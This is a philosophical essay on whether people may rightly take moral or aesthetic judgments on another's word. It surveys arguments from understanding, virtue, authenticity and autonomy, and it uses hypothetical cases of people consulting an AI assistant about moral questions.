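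The philosopher Julia Markovits goes further and argues that acting on testimony can have full moral worth. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the doctor's word gives the patient a good reason to take it, so a patient who takes it does the right thing for the right reason. Hills responds that the doctor still has medical expertise the patient lacks, and that a moral adviser likewise has something the person following her advice lacks. This seems correct, although the patient's lack of expertise doesn't make his decision any worse.

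Like Sreenivasan's defence of the host, Sliwa's reply is less convincing when the person could have found the answer. Eleanor had time to think and could have begun by asking what happens to the animals, so she passed up a chance to act for the right reasons. She may still do so later if she reads about farming, comes to see why her friend was right, and goes on refusing meat because of what she has learned.

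### Whether testimony can give understanding

Hills thinks understanding resembles a skill, and that people develop it by practice. Many philosophers instead treat it as a kind of knowledge. On this view, which Sliwa defends in later work, a woman called Mary who understands why eating meat is wrong simply knows some reasons that Eleanor doesn't, and could tell her what they are. The dispute matters less here than it may seem because, as Hills points out, even people who count knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, as a kind of knowledge accept that it is hard to pass on by telling.

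Giving someone the reasons along with the verdict does not always help. Andreas Mogensen describes Danielle, whose friend tells her that a war is unjust and explains why. If Danielle takes the friend's word for all of it, she seems as dependent on the friend as if she had heard only the verdict. Covaci (2019) gives a more everyday example. After an episode of a medical drama, Maria objects that the doctor should have respected a patient's informed decision even though he disagreed with it. Jennifer had thought it was fine to override the patient because it saved his life. She gives up her view because she knows Maria is better informed about medical ethics, so she is deferring even though she has heard the reason.

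For Covaci, the difference is whether the hearer sees how the reasons support the verdict. Covaci suggests testing this by asking what the hearer would believe if the explanation turned out to be false. Someone who believed the verdict because of the explanation would stop believing the verdict, but someone who was relying on the speaker might keep believing it and assume there was some other reason for it.

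Boyd argues that testimony can nonetheless be a source of understanding if the hearer already grasps some of the relevant moral reasons. In one example, Sarah knows that she shouldn't hit her sister, because it would hurt her and causing pain is bad. She has never applied this thought to her brother, and she hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah can connect this to what she already grasps, so she now understands why she shouldn't hit him either. In Boyd's other main example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures for pleasure. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that he shouldn't, because they are really smart.

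Boyd calls such testimony cooperative, because the hearer's own beliefs and reasons provide much of the explanation and justification for what she comes to believe. In predominantly deferential testimony, nearly all of it comes from the speaker. Sam's call to his friend is an example. Sam lacks the background that an adult should have, so the answer connects with little that he already understands. Boyd denies that moral testimony in general is a moral problem, but he leaves open whether relying on the predominantly deferential kind is.

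One could object that Sarah and Sascha merely infer a conclusion from what they hear. A logic student may come to understand a theorem when her teacher suggests a different method of proof, but she would still understand it if she stopped trusting the teacher, because her understanding doesn't rest on the teacher's word. Boyd answers that Sarah is different, because she would lose her belief about her brother, and her understanding with it, if she came to distrust her mother on moral matters.

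This answer weakens his case. If Sarah has really grasped that her brother feels pain just as her sister does, she should keep her belief even without her mother's authority. If she would lose the belief without that authority, she probably had not understood. Sascha does depend on his sister's word, but mainly for the fact that cuttlefish are intelligent, and few pessimists object to trusting people on facts. Boyd is still right that a single sentence can bring a prepared listener to understand, which matters in practice. In a later paper on moral testimony (2019), Hills herself distinguishes transmission, which gives the hearer second-hand knowledge, from propagation, a way of teaching that gives the hearer first-hand knowledge. Sarah's mother may have taught her by propagation.

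Jones and Schroeter (2014) challenge Hills on people who rely on others for the reasons behind a moral judgment as well as the judgment itself. They argue that there are real drawbacks to denying that people can be properly oriented towards reasons they learn from others. Peter, the housemate who is bad at spotting sexism, may illustrate one of them. If he listens carefully to the women, takes their word about what made a candidate's behaviour sexist, and acts on it, it seems harsh to say that he hasn't responded to sexism at all.

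### Whether a missing good makes reliance bad

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may claim too much, as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues. Before Eleanor asks her friend, she neither knows that eating meat is wrong nor understands why. Afterwards she knows it, and she understands no less than before. If she had already understood why, her friend's agreement wouldn't have taken that understanding away, and it might have kept her from changing her mind when she later met a clever bad argument. The value of understanding is a reason to keep thinking after hearing a reliable verdict, but not to ignore the verdict. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* similarly argues that deference may fall short of the best state and still be an important improvement.

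The distinction matters because Hills made a stronger claim in 2009, that the importance of understanding gives people strong reasons not to believe moral testimony or follow moral experts. Hills can accept Chappell's reply and still say that Eleanor should think further, but she needs another claim to show that Eleanor shouldn't have believed her friend in the meantime.

In her later account of moral judgement, Hills thinks it is difficult, though perhaps not impossible, for people to work out an answer through their own understanding when they already believe it on other grounds, because the question then seems closed. A woman who grew up believing on her family's word that abortion is always wrong would typically have to suspend that belief before she could judge the matter for herself. But students often look for a proof of a theorem they already know to be true, and knowing the result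 can help them see where to look. Some people may find it hard to do the same with a moral verdict, but not everyone does.

Refusing testimony also carries a risk by Hills's own standard. Nobody can understand why a false verdict is true, so a person who reasons alone and gets the answer wrong has neither understanding nor knowledge. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines that Anna, the journalist leaving for a conflict zone, thinks carefully about her family and decides to lie to them when she should have told the truth. He argues that she has a good partial grasp of what matters in her situation. But she can't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe that it is. A reliable friend's verdict might have prompted her to reconsider and find what she had missed.

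The philosopher Laura Callahan reworked the argument in 2018 in a way that answers part of Chappell's challenge. On her account, full moral understanding includes motivation, so someone who can explain why an act is wrong but is unmoved by it does not fully understand. She also claims that deferring takes away people's incentive to acquire this richer understanding. The argument needed this second claim. Once Eleanor has the verdict, she can order the right meal, and she no longer faces the practical problem that might have made her think about animals. On this view, her reliance may keep her from an understanding that she would otherwise have gained.

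Dishaw illustrates what an account based only on explanation leaves out. A hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. He can explain that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to people who could no longer afford the medicine, but he doesn't treat that as a reason against doing it. Callahan sees a failure of motivation in such cases. Dishaw thinks the manager also makes a mistake in reasoning, unlike a weak-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and does it anyway. On either view, Eleanor could learn to recite everything that is wrong with eating meat and still lack something that Hills's argument was meant to protect.

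Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, objects that Callahan hasn't adequately shown that deference removes the incentive, and disputes that this kind of understanding is especially important in morality. The first objection is about how people behave, which probably varies. A student who looks up the answer at the back of the book may use it to find her mistake, or she may stop working on the problem. If most people stop, Callahan has a good reason for caution about advisers who are always available. Otherwise, the argument supports only the more modest claim that people should keep thinking after they have accepted an answer.

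Fletcher grants that deference sometimes has the bad effects Hills describes, but doubts that they explain why it seems so odd, or why people so rarely form a moral belief solely on someone's say-so. Few people can be holding back to protect their moral understanding. He adds that deference about art, and about what is good for oneself, seems odd in the same way. If he is right, understanding is part of what people lose by deferring, but its loss does not fully explain the unease about deference.

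### An assistant that explains itself

Eleanor's friend gave her one sentence, but an assistant can give a verdict with its reasons and answer each objection in turn. It can also help a user practise each of the abilities that Hills lists. The user can restate the explanation in her own words and ask what she has left out. The assistant can describe a new case and ask for her verdict, or give her a verdict and ask her to find the reason. A patient friend could do all this too, though few friends have the time.

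This gives users a way to answer the objection, but doesn't answer it by itself. An explanation is just more testimony until the user sees for herself how the reasons support the verdict, and she may simply trust it, as Danielle does. If she asks the assistant about every new case, she collects verdicts but gains little skill in reaching them. The assistant may also be wrong about the reasons, and then a user who masters its explanation still doesn't understand. She may also master a correct explanation without caring about it, like the hedge fund manager. Experiments can test how often users take up an assistant's reasons at all.

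Suppose Rosa, who runs a small design team, shows a client a layout by her junior colleague Ben and lets the client think she made it. She later asks an AI assistant whether she did anything wrong. It replies that she did, because Ben lost credit that could have helped his career and he had not agreed to give it up. Rosa objects that the firm pays Ben and owns his work. The assistant answers that his salary entitles the firm to use the layout but doesn't settle who should get the credit. She partly accepts this, then asks why it is all right for a politician to deliver a speech that someone else wrote. The assistant asks what she thinks the difference is. She says that the speechwriter took the job knowing that nobody would name her.

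The assistant then describes a photographer who accepts a higher fee to let a magazine print his pictures without his name, and asks Rosa what she thinks. She says the magazine does him no wrong, since he chose to sell the credit. Next, the assistant says it would be wrong to put Ben's name on a report he had never seen, and asks why. She says he would get praise he hadn't earned, then adds that he would take the blame for mistakes he had no chance to catch. She has now followed an explanation, applied it to new cases and found a reason for herself. If she learned the next day that the assistant is often wrong about life at work, she could still tell Ben what she had done to him and why she was sorry.

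Rosa could also respond differently to the same first reply. She reads that she was in the wrong, skims the reason, and asks for a short apology to send to Ben. The assistant writes a good one that mentions the credit he lost, and she sends it. Ben is better off than if she had decided for herself that she had done nothing wrong, so it was worth asking. But Rosa's only reason for believing she wronged him is that the assistant said so. If Ben wrote back that he had wanted his name kept out of it, she wouldn't know whether she still had anything to apologise for. A month later she leaves an analyst's name off a report to save space, and it doesn't occur to her that this might be the same mistake.

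## The arguments from virtue, authenticity and autonomy

If Ben learned that an assistant had written Rosa's apology, he might complain that she didn't feel sorry, or that the words weren't hers. He could make either complaint even if she could explain exactly what she had done wrong. Some philosophers think such complaints identify what is wrong with moral deference better than Hills's argument about understanding does.

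Howell imagines two people to show that understanding can't be all that matters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so nothing ever strikes him as wrong. He asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause needless pain, and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. Once he has the answers, he can work out the rest and explain it as well as anyone. Ursula has no theory, struggles to follow complicated arguments, and defers to others about the reasons for what she does. But she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell finds Urkel seriously deficient and Ursula in some ways admirable, which would be hard to explain if a lack of understanding were the only thing wrong with people who defer.

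### A belief that stands alone

Howell's own explanation starts from what a virtue is. A generous person gives reliably, is glad to give, and has beliefs about when she should, and these support one another. Someone who takes a moral belief on trust gets only the belief. Similarly, a person can learn from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it.

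Suppose Leila's father can no longer live alone. She asks an AI assistant whether she ought to take him in. It correctly says yes, and she believes it without considering why. Howell would look for a fault in Leila herself, not in her asking or in her acting on the answer. Needing to ask may show that she feels less for her father than she should, though it may only show that the question is hard. When she takes him in, she acts on her trust in the assistant, and any love or gratitude she has plays no part. Because her belief is not connected to her feelings or her other beliefs, it may do little to change them. She may resent every hour he is there, and she may not notice that whatever obliges her to help also obliges her brother.

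Howell's Gary the Googler distrusts his own intuitions and consults Google Morals on every moral question he meets. Howell grants that Gary wants to do the right thing and that this is a virtue, but it is the only virtue Gary's actions display. He may do many honest and selfless things without doing them out of honesty or selflessness.

Howell also applies the explanation to his example of a man with amnesia who learns that he once thought abortion was wrong. The man has no more reason to distrust his former judgement than his present one, yet adopting the belief still seems wrong. On Howell's account, this is because the belief fitted the man's feelings and other values then but no longer does. Likewise, if he learned that he would oppose abortion in ten years' time, he would have no more support for that view today.

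The case would probably feel different if the man had lost only the belief and kept the feelings that went with it. He might then read his old diary with relief, because it put into words something that already disturbed him. Howell's explanation predicts this difference, which counts in its favour.

An assistant that keeps notes on its user could put her in the amnesiac's position even if her memory is intact. If Leila told it three years ago that family comes before career, and it relies on that note today, its verdict will reflect the values she had then. If she has since changed her mind, the verdict may suit her no better than a stranger's.

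Crisp defends a related view, which he calls phronetic, after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. A person with practical wisdom sees what a situation requires and does it for the right reasons, so someone who has to defer falls short. Crisp was answering Lillehammer (2014), who denied in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* that moral testimony poses a distinctive puzzle and doubted that relying on it is always objectionable. Since Crisp claims only that deferring is bad in one respect, the two may not disagree much. Covaci finds claims about ideal virtue almost trivial, because everyone already knew that a perfectly virtuous person would not need to ask.

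Fletcher emphasises emotion. In his example, someone on the way to a boxing match meets a friend, who tells him that the stadium is on 21st Street and then that watching boxing is morally wrong. He believes both and goes back to his hotel. Only the second belief seems odd, which Fletcher explains by saying that it lacks the feeling that should go with a moral judgement. Fileva objects that a person may feel nothing about a calamity in a distant country and still judge, for good moral reasons, that it is terrible. Nobody thinks she has reached her judgement in the wrong way. This is a problem for an explanation based on feeling alone, but less of a problem for Howell, since the person's belief is at least connected with her other moral beliefs.

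### What upbringing supplies

An optimist can reply that nobody builds a character alone. Howell agrees that children must defer, though he thinks parents shape them mainly by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and much less by telling them what is right. If so, whether a person's moral beliefs and feelings fit together depends partly on moral luck, since nobody chooses their parents. A woman raised among people who despise foreigners can have beliefs and feelings that fit together just as well as those of a woman who was raised among generous people and finds that generosity comes naturally.

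The second woman needs a belief that doesn't fit her feelings. If a reliable friend tells her that the family next door deserves the same help as anyone else, and she accepts it, the belief will clash with her feelings for a while, and that clash may be how she starts to improve. Howell can rightly say that she would be better still if she felt what she now believes, but this gives her no reason to reject her friend's word.

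Covaci adds that Gary and Urkel are unfair examples, because they had their defects before they asked anyone anything, so their cases don't show that deference itself is at fault. People who care enough about a moral question to ask someone will usually try to connect the answer with what they already think. Reasoning for oneself doesn't guarantee the harmony that Howell wants either, since a person can work out that she should give more to charity and feel no inclination to do it.

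Knutzen doubts that virtue could be the basic explanation. A shopkeeper who gives a child the right change shows virtue because honesty was already the right course. Whether Leila shows a lack of virtue by deferring likewise depends on whether she ought to defer, and the appeal to virtue doesn't settle that. This objection seems sound against anyone who uses virtue to decide when to defer. But Howell mostly uses virtue to describe what a person still lacks after deferring, and the appeal to virtue works better for that purpose.

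It also helps explain why the source of an AI's values matters. If the assistant reasons from the gratitude Leila already feels towards her father, she can connect its verdict to that feeling.

### Whether the belief is one's own

Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, traces the unease about deference to the ideal of being true to oneself. He describes authenticity as a "harmony between the inner and outer facets of a person". The argument runs roughly as follows:

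1. A person's values and ideals help to make up who she is, in a way that her knowledge of street names does not.
2. Being authentic means thinking and acting in ways that express who she is.
3. A moral belief that she takes from an adviser expresses the adviser's values.
4. So if she is able to work out a moral question for herself, authenticity requires her to do so.

This would explain why nobody minds asking for directions to the stadium. Mogensen supports the first premise with research by the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols, which suggests that people see a person's moral sensibility as what defines her identity.

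Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether this ideal really lies behind the unease. In her first study, 451 people in the United States read about Hills's Eleanor, who either took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong or thought it through and reached the same conclusion. People who read that she deferred felt less positive about her and were much less likely to agree that she was being true to herself. A second study, with about 900 people, added two versions in which the friend tells Eleanor that meat cooks best on a searing pan. These were the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7 with 4 as the neutral point:

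| What Eleanor does | Being true to herself | Readers' feelings about her |
|---|---|---|
| Defers about whether eating meat is wrong | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| Thinks it through | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| Defers about how to cook meat | 4.85 | 4.94 |
| Looks into it herself | 5.60 | 4.94 |

Readers thought Eleanor somewhat less authentic when she deferred about cooking, but they didn't like her any less for it. In Brick's statistical analysis, the authenticity ratings accounted for about 70% of the difference in feeling between the two moral versions. This supports Mogensen's account of where the unease comes from, but readers who disliked Eleanor for some other reason may have rated her less authentic as a result. Some may also have found her lazy, because the story in which she defers about eating meat says that she asked her friend "rather than thinking further", and the matching story about cooking does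 not. Even so, readers felt neutral about her on average, so the unease that philosophers describe seems fairly mild.

Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal deserves much weight. He leaves open why people value authenticity and whether they should. In a later paper, *Is identity illusory?* (2020), he argues that nothing in reality corresponds to the line people draw between a person's central and peripheral traits. If he is right, the first premise is true only of how people think of themselves. Brick reports that Mogensen takes this to favour optimism, since the unease would then rest on an ideal that doesn't survive scrutiny.

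Others have tried to save the ideal of authenticity. Brick (2022), in *Recovering Authenticity*, defends a version she revised to meet earlier objections. *Becoming authentic* starts from the paradox that a person needs an authentic self to act authentically, but can only acquire one by acting authentically. It proposes to solve this with a social conception of the self, on which other people are part of who someone is. If that is correct, a woman who adopts her mother's judgement may not be betraying herself. It is much less clear that software could be part of her in the same way.

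Authenticity also matters to the people one deals with. The philosopher Knut Olav Skarsaune imagines a city where everyone consults a highly reliable Google Morals before each encounter. Its citizens always treat one another fairly, but they never learn what the people they meet value. Skarsaune concludes that people want authenticity from those close to them when little is at stake, and deference from strangers when a lot is at stake. He has no general answer for close relationships with high stakes, such as Leila's with her father. Her father would probably like to know that she wants him there, but he also needs her to make the right decision.

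Optimists can point to people who know they have a blind spot. Covaci describes Robert, who grew up in a sexist family and is trying to change, but still has trouble recognising sexism. A colleague tells him that some people in her country think women who dress immodestly lose the right not to be harassed. Robert asks a friend, who says that harassment is wrong however a woman dresses, and the next day he tells his colleague that he thinks so too. Covaci can't see what would have been good about Robert showing his colleague the attitudes he grew up with. Robert's wish to improve is also part of who he is, and he acts on it by asking his friend.

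Robert would mislead his colleague only if he let her think that he had never been in any doubt. Brick suggests that people who dislike moral deference may suspect this sort of posing, where someone passes off another person's judgement as their own. People who consult an assistant can easily pose, because nobody else was in the conversation. Leila could just as easily be honest and tell her father that she wasn't sure what to do and asked an AI. He would then know that she had cared enough to ask.

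### What independence is good for

Many people would say that someone who defers gives up her autonomy. The philosopher Julia Driver considers whether a special need for autonomy in moral judgement explains why people are less willing to recognise experts on morality than on art, even though they tend to think morality is more objective. She argues that it doesn't, because someone who borrows a critic's opinion of a painting has equally failed to judge for herself. She suggests instead that it is harder to qualify as a moral expert, and that borrowing a moral judgement seems more serious because people regard moral norms as more binding.

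Howell sees no loss of autonomy in deferring. Leila freely decides to ask the assistant, and she is still free to ignore its answer. Everyone's decisions depend on countless outside influences, so if dependence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. But he notes that when an adviser deliberately misleads someone, people put most of the blame on the adviser, because the adviser has used that person as a tool. By the same reasoning, a company that trained its assistant to steer users for the company's benefit would deserve most of the blame.

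Knutzen agrees that talk of autonomy names the problem without explaining it. He asks what independent judgement is good for, and begins with how adults teach children. When Johnny hits Suzy, adults forbid it, but they also point out that he hurt her and ask how he would feel in her place. They hope he will eventually see such things without their help. Knutzen offers four reasons why this is a good aim.

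Like Hills, he points out that people expect each other to justify what they do. If Leila's brother asks why their father shouldn't go into a home, she can think up reasons on the spot, but they won't be the reasons she acted on. Moral norms also contain mistakes, and people who defer don't help find them, and they spread any mistakes their advisers make. Independent thinkers help science too, but most people can't contribute to physics, whereas ordinary adults have the concepts and experience to contribute to moral thought.

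Knutzen's third reason is that people should understand the point of rules that constrain them so much. He imagines a society that makes everyone hop on one foot at the bus stop and shuns anyone who refuses, though its members have no idea why they must follow this burdensome rule. Someone who takes all her morality on trust is in a similar position, even if the rules she follows are good ones. His last reason is that deferring too much leaves a person less skilled at answering new moral questions, because she has answers to particular questions but knows few of the connections between them. Knutzen cites psychological research in which people who looked for explanations were more likely to discover general rules.

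These reasons are supposed to explain how deference can be both regrettable and right. They favor thinking for oneself by default, but other reasons can outweigh them. They still count when outweighed, just as a person who justifiably harms someone may owe an apology. If the hospital is sending Leila's father home tomorrow, she may be right to take the assistant's word tonight, but she should still think the question through once he has settled in.

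Knutzen claims that his account has an advantage over Hills's. If the reason to think for oneself were the chance of gaining understanding, it would be weaker for less educated people and for harder questions, which he finds implausible. His four reasons apply to nearly every competent adult, since someone who reflects and gets the answer wrong can still justify herself to others and practise her reasoning.

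### The people affected

But her mistake may hurt other people. Suppose Leila refuses to consult a wiser adviser because she wants to be the kind of person who decides for herself, and as a result puts her father in a home where he is miserable. An optimist can fairly say that she cared more about her own moral record than about him. The same criticism applies to someone who refuses good advice to protect her virtue or authenticity.

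Knutzen answers that parents may bring up their own children even if someone else would do it better and the children lose something as a result. Likewise, he argues, people needn't live the morally safest lives they can. They must take reasonable precautions, and they should defer if they have to act, the stakes are substantial, and they have good reason to think someone else would judge better. His example is deciding whether to turn off a coma patient's life support.

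The comparison is convincing when little is at stake. Parents lose this latitude when a child faces serious harm, and Leila's choice could determine how her father spends his last years. By Knutzen's own standard, she should probably ask. But his position is harder to criticize as self-absorbed than the other two, because other people also benefit when she can justify herself and notice mistakes in common norms. Jones and Schroeter argue that people who deliberate with others about morality may sometimes have to defer to them, and that people who trust themselves too much can derail the deliberation.

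Knutzen's point about spreading mistakes is more serious when the adviser is an AI. If Leila's friend is wrong about what children owe their parents, a few people may pick up the mistake from her, but a widely used assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. This gives society a reason to want many people to keep thinking about such questions for themselves. It doesn't show that Leila would do better to decide alone, since a single user adds very little to the danger.

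### Whose values, and how often

Covaci bases her own pessimism on the difference between deferring once and deferring repeatedly. She argues that repeated deference is bad to the extent that it replaces practical deliberation, or figuring out what to do, because people develop this capacity by using it. On this view, Leila loses almost nothing by asking one question about her father. But if she also asks how often to take him out, whether to pay for a nurse and what to say to her brother, she loses a chance to practise each time. Only experiments can show how much skill people lose by deferring repeatedly.

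An assistant that works from Leila's own values seems preferable by all the arguments so far, at least for a single question, but relying on it every week has a drawback. Howell says that people revise their principles when they see that these have unacceptable consequences. Leila might believe that family comes first until she works out that this would mean giving up a job she loves, and then realise that she never quite meant it. If the assistant works this out for her and she simply accepts the result, it will have applied her principle faithfully, but she will have missed a chance to reconsider it.

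Leila may be harmed less if she takes a new value from an assistant only once. Suppose it tells her that she owes her father care even though he neglected her as a child, which she has never believed. If she accepts this, her deference is foundational, and for now she has neither the feelings nor the reasons to support the belief. But if she takes him into her spare room, she can think about it while he lives there. She may come to agree, or she may decide that she never owed him this and is doing him a kindness. This would be much harder if she regularly took new values from the assistant, because each would arrive before she had made up her mind about the last, and she would have fewer settled views of her own to judge it by.

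## Whether one can know that something is beautiful on another's word

In 1790 Immanuel Kant wrote that if a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it will not make him agree, because other people's agreement proves nothing about beauty. He thought facts were different, since a man may reasonably accept what many others report seeing even if he believes he saw something else. Hopkins explains in *Beauty and Testimony* (2000) that by "proof" Kant means only decent grounds. The man in Kant's example disagrees with the crowd, but Hopkins thinks Kant would say the same about someone who had not yet formed an opinion.

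The best-known form of this view is the philosopher Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, on which people must judge a thing's aesthetic value from their own experience of it and can't pass such judgments on to one another "except within very narrow limits". Wollheim contrasted these judgments with moral knowledge. People can condemn a massacre after reading about it in a newspaper, and Eleanor could judge factory farming without visiting a farm. So even if the principle explains what is wrong with taking a friend's word about a painting, it explains little about moral deference.

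### What counts as first-hand experience

Read strictly, the principle would stop anyone who hasn't been to Agra from judging that the Taj Mahal is beautiful. Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, therefore lets people judge from pictures, although these work better for some things than others. Reproductions preserve the blandness of Edward Hopper's paintings but lose much of Cézanne's intensity. He also lets people use their imagination, as they do when deciding which clothes to wear together.

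Someone who judges a thing's beauty from a photograph is judging features he can see for himself, not taking the photographer's word. Lopes's *Aesthetic Acquaintance* gives the example of the Nakasen-do, an old Japanese highway. A traveller can call the road beautiful without describing it, but she can't show its beauty in a picture without also showing some of the features that seem to make it beautiful.

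Conceptual art is a harder case. The score of John Cage's *4′33″* instructs musicians not to play for four minutes and thirty-three seconds. Louise Hanson argues that people can judge the artistic value of such works from a description. Sauchelli replies in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) that many of these judgments aren't aesthetic. A reader can learn from a book that Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal presented as a sculpture, is a seminal work, but that is a claim about its place in art history. Sauchelli adds that if some conceptual works are simply ideas, a good paraphrase may give the reader the work itself or an adequate substitute.

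This reply is less convincing when someone calls *Fountain* witty, which seems to be an aesthetic judgment. Abell (2026) argues in *Art and Aesthetic Appreciation by Description* that a description can let a well-informed reader appreciate such a work, as long as she responds to the work directly rather than inferring what it must be like. She may find *Fountain* funny when she learns what Duchamp did, but not when she learns only that it is witty. Probably no description could do the same for Artemisia Gentileschi's painting of Judith killing Holofernes.

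The philosopher Errol Lord proposes a weaker principle, that people need acquaintance with a specific aesthetic property rather than with the work that has it. Sauchelli defends a similar version. He suggests that the balance of Titian's *Diana and Actaeon* can give a viewer a reasonably good sense of the balance of *Diana and Callisto*. By contrast, someone who taps on a painting while blindfolded is acquainted with the object but not with its visual properties. This version allows people to rely on photographs and recordings, but not on bare verdicts.

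Lord and Sauchelli use the weaker principle for different purposes. Sauchelli treats it as a condition on justified aesthetic judgment, so it supports pessimism. Lord argues that direct access gives people what he calls appreciative knowledge, which lets them respond to a work as it deserves. He doesn't rule out deference, and he describes himself as a moderate optimist about both art and ethics. The weaker principle can therefore survive the counterexamples without settling whether people can know that something is beautiful on another's word.

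### From a work's features to its beauty

One argument that people can't know something is beautiful on another's word starts from Frank Sibley's claim that no list of a work's non-aesthetic features implies that it has a given aesthetic feature. Lopes illustrates the point with a curve whose equation is y(x² + a²) = a³. Someone who has the equation can work out the position of every point on the curve, but the equation doesn't imply that the curve is graceful.

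Some pessimists build on Sibley's claim as follows:

1. A work's beauty depends on its non-aesthetic features, such as its shapes and colours.
2. No rule leads from those features to its beauty.
3. Each beautiful work is therefore beautiful in its own way, which a person can grasp only by experiencing the work.
4. Someone who has not grasped this does not properly understand the claim that the work is beautiful, so she can't know that it is true.

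Malcolm Budd rejects the last step. A person can know that a friend's new car is green without knowing its exact shade, provided she knows what green is. Likewise, she can know that a vase is graceful without knowing the particular form its grace takes. Budd agrees that she can't yet appreciate the vase, because appreciating it means perceiving its grace. *Knowledge of things and aesthetic testimony* (Ranalli, 2023) similarly argues that first-hand experience is superior because it offers several distinctive epistemic goods, while testimony offers fewer.

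Budd's reply seems right. Sibley's claim is a good reason not to infer beauty from a description, but a person who takes a critic's word doesn't make that inference. If she infers anything, it is from the critic's record and motives. Sibley's claim also has no obvious parallel in ethics, since people often reason from general principles to verdicts about cases they haven't seen.

### Whether the witnesses are reliable

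If nothing prevents aesthetic knowledge from passing between people, optimists have to explain why relying on critics seems strange. Hills imagines that the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time. Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn to form a confident opinion just by taking the editor's word.

Aaron Meskin argues that people distrust aesthetic testimony because it is often unreliable. In his view, people who talk about art are more often insincere than people who talk about other things, because of snobbery, and more often incompetent, because they lack the education to judge. His explanation fits the fact that people seem less suspicious of testimony about natural beauty, since a hiker who praises a valley needs less training and has less to gain by pretending. But it is hard to show that aesthetic testimony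 is less reliable than other testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the unease tends to remain when philosophers stipulate that the speaker is a good judge.

The philosopher Rebecca Wallbank suggests that the trouble with taking a critic's word is that hearers can't tell whether critics are reliable, not that critics are unreliable. Evelyn can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window, but she can check a critic only against her own taste. If she liked 27 of the 28 films a friend recommended, that is good evidence that they have similar taste, but not that their taste is good.

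This is enough if Evelyn only wants a film she will like. If she wants to know whether a film is great, Wallbank's point gives her as much reason to doubt her own judgment as her friend's. Hopkins makes this objection to pessimists who appeal to widespread disagreement about art. If disagreement makes it too hard to identify good judges, Evelyn has no more reason to trust herself after watching the film than to trust the editor beforehand. The same difficulty affects moral advice, because checking an adviser's past verdicts usually means relying on one's own moral judgment.

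### Knowledge that people may not use

In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), Hopkins argues that testimony could give aesthetic knowledge under good conditions. Suppose Evelyn judged the 28 films correctly, so her friend was right about 27 of them, or 96%. The friend then praises another film, which is in fact excellent, and Evelyn has no particular reason to expect it to be bad. If a good track record can ever give someone knowledge, it could do so here. A pessimist who still objects to Evelyn adopting her friend's opinion must do so on other grounds.

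This is unusability pessimism, and Hopkins calls the rule behind it a norm of use. The rule forbids believing something one is in a position to know. Hopkins thinks experts already follow such norms, though they may sound incoherent because the point of believing something is to get it right. A historian may regard a colleague's judgment as at least as good as her own and still refuse to accept his answer to a central question in her field until she has worked through the evidence.

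Hopkins considers two possible norms for art but endorses neither. The first, which he calls the Requirement, says that a person has a right to an aesthetic belief only if she grasps the aesthetic grounds for it. To believe that a pot is beautiful, she would have to know which aspects of its shape, colour and texture make it beautiful, and have some sense of how they do so. The second is the acquaintance principle, read as a rule about what people may believe rather than what they can know. If there were a sound rule of taste, someone could satisfy the Requirement by reasoning from it to the beauty of a pot, but she would still violate the acquaintance principle if she had never seen the pot.

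An obvious objection is that people often rightly choose films on a friend's recommendation. Hopkins replies that the norm doesn't apply when someone can neither remain undecided nor find out for herself. Evelyn, for example, can't watch every film showing this week before choosing one. Once she has seen a film, the norm applies again, and Hopkins thinks her friend's praise should count for nothing, even if she still can't decide whether it was any good. He sees this as an advantage over optimism, because an optimist has to explain why evidence that was good before she saw the film should be worthless afterwards.

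A determined optimist will deny that an aesthetic judgment taken on another's word is worthless, and Hopkins admits he has no argument that would change her mind. Moral cases make the optimist's position more attractive. If Tom and Sara have thought hard about whether to ask his parents for money and still can't decide, it would be strange to tell them to ignore a sensible friend. Hopkins could answer that the norm against deferring no longer applies because they have to do something about the wedding, whereas Evelyn can go home without an opinion of the film. On this account, moral deference is acceptable more often than aesthetic deference partly because people more often have to act on the answer.

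### Admiring a painting one has never seen

Whiting thinks Hopkins concedes too much. In *The Glass is Half Empty* (2015), he argues that bare testimony never gives aesthetic knowledge. He compares two people. Dave tells Hayley that Kelly ran a marathon in under three hours, and Hayley admires Kelly for it. A friend tells Harry that Rembrandt's *Abraham's Sacrifice* is good, and Harry, who hasn't seen the painting, admires it. Hayley's admiration seems rational, but Harry's does not. Harry has no idea what is good about the painting.

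Whiting's argument has four steps:

1. Harry's belief that the painting is good does not make it rational for him to admire it.
2. Other beliefs that rest on testimony can make admiration rational, as Hayley's does.
3. The best explanation of the difference is that Harry's belief is not rational.
4. A belief that is not rational is not knowledge.

Harry therefore does not know that the painting is good. Whiting allows that Harry may know that his friend thinks it is good, or even that it is probably good.

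The comparison seems unfair to Harry, because Dave told Hayley what Kelly had done. If Dave had said only that Kelly had done something admirable, Hayley would have known no more than Harry about what she was supposed to admire. Her admiration would seem just as hollow. But it would be odd to deny that she could know, on Dave's word, that Kelly had done something admirable.

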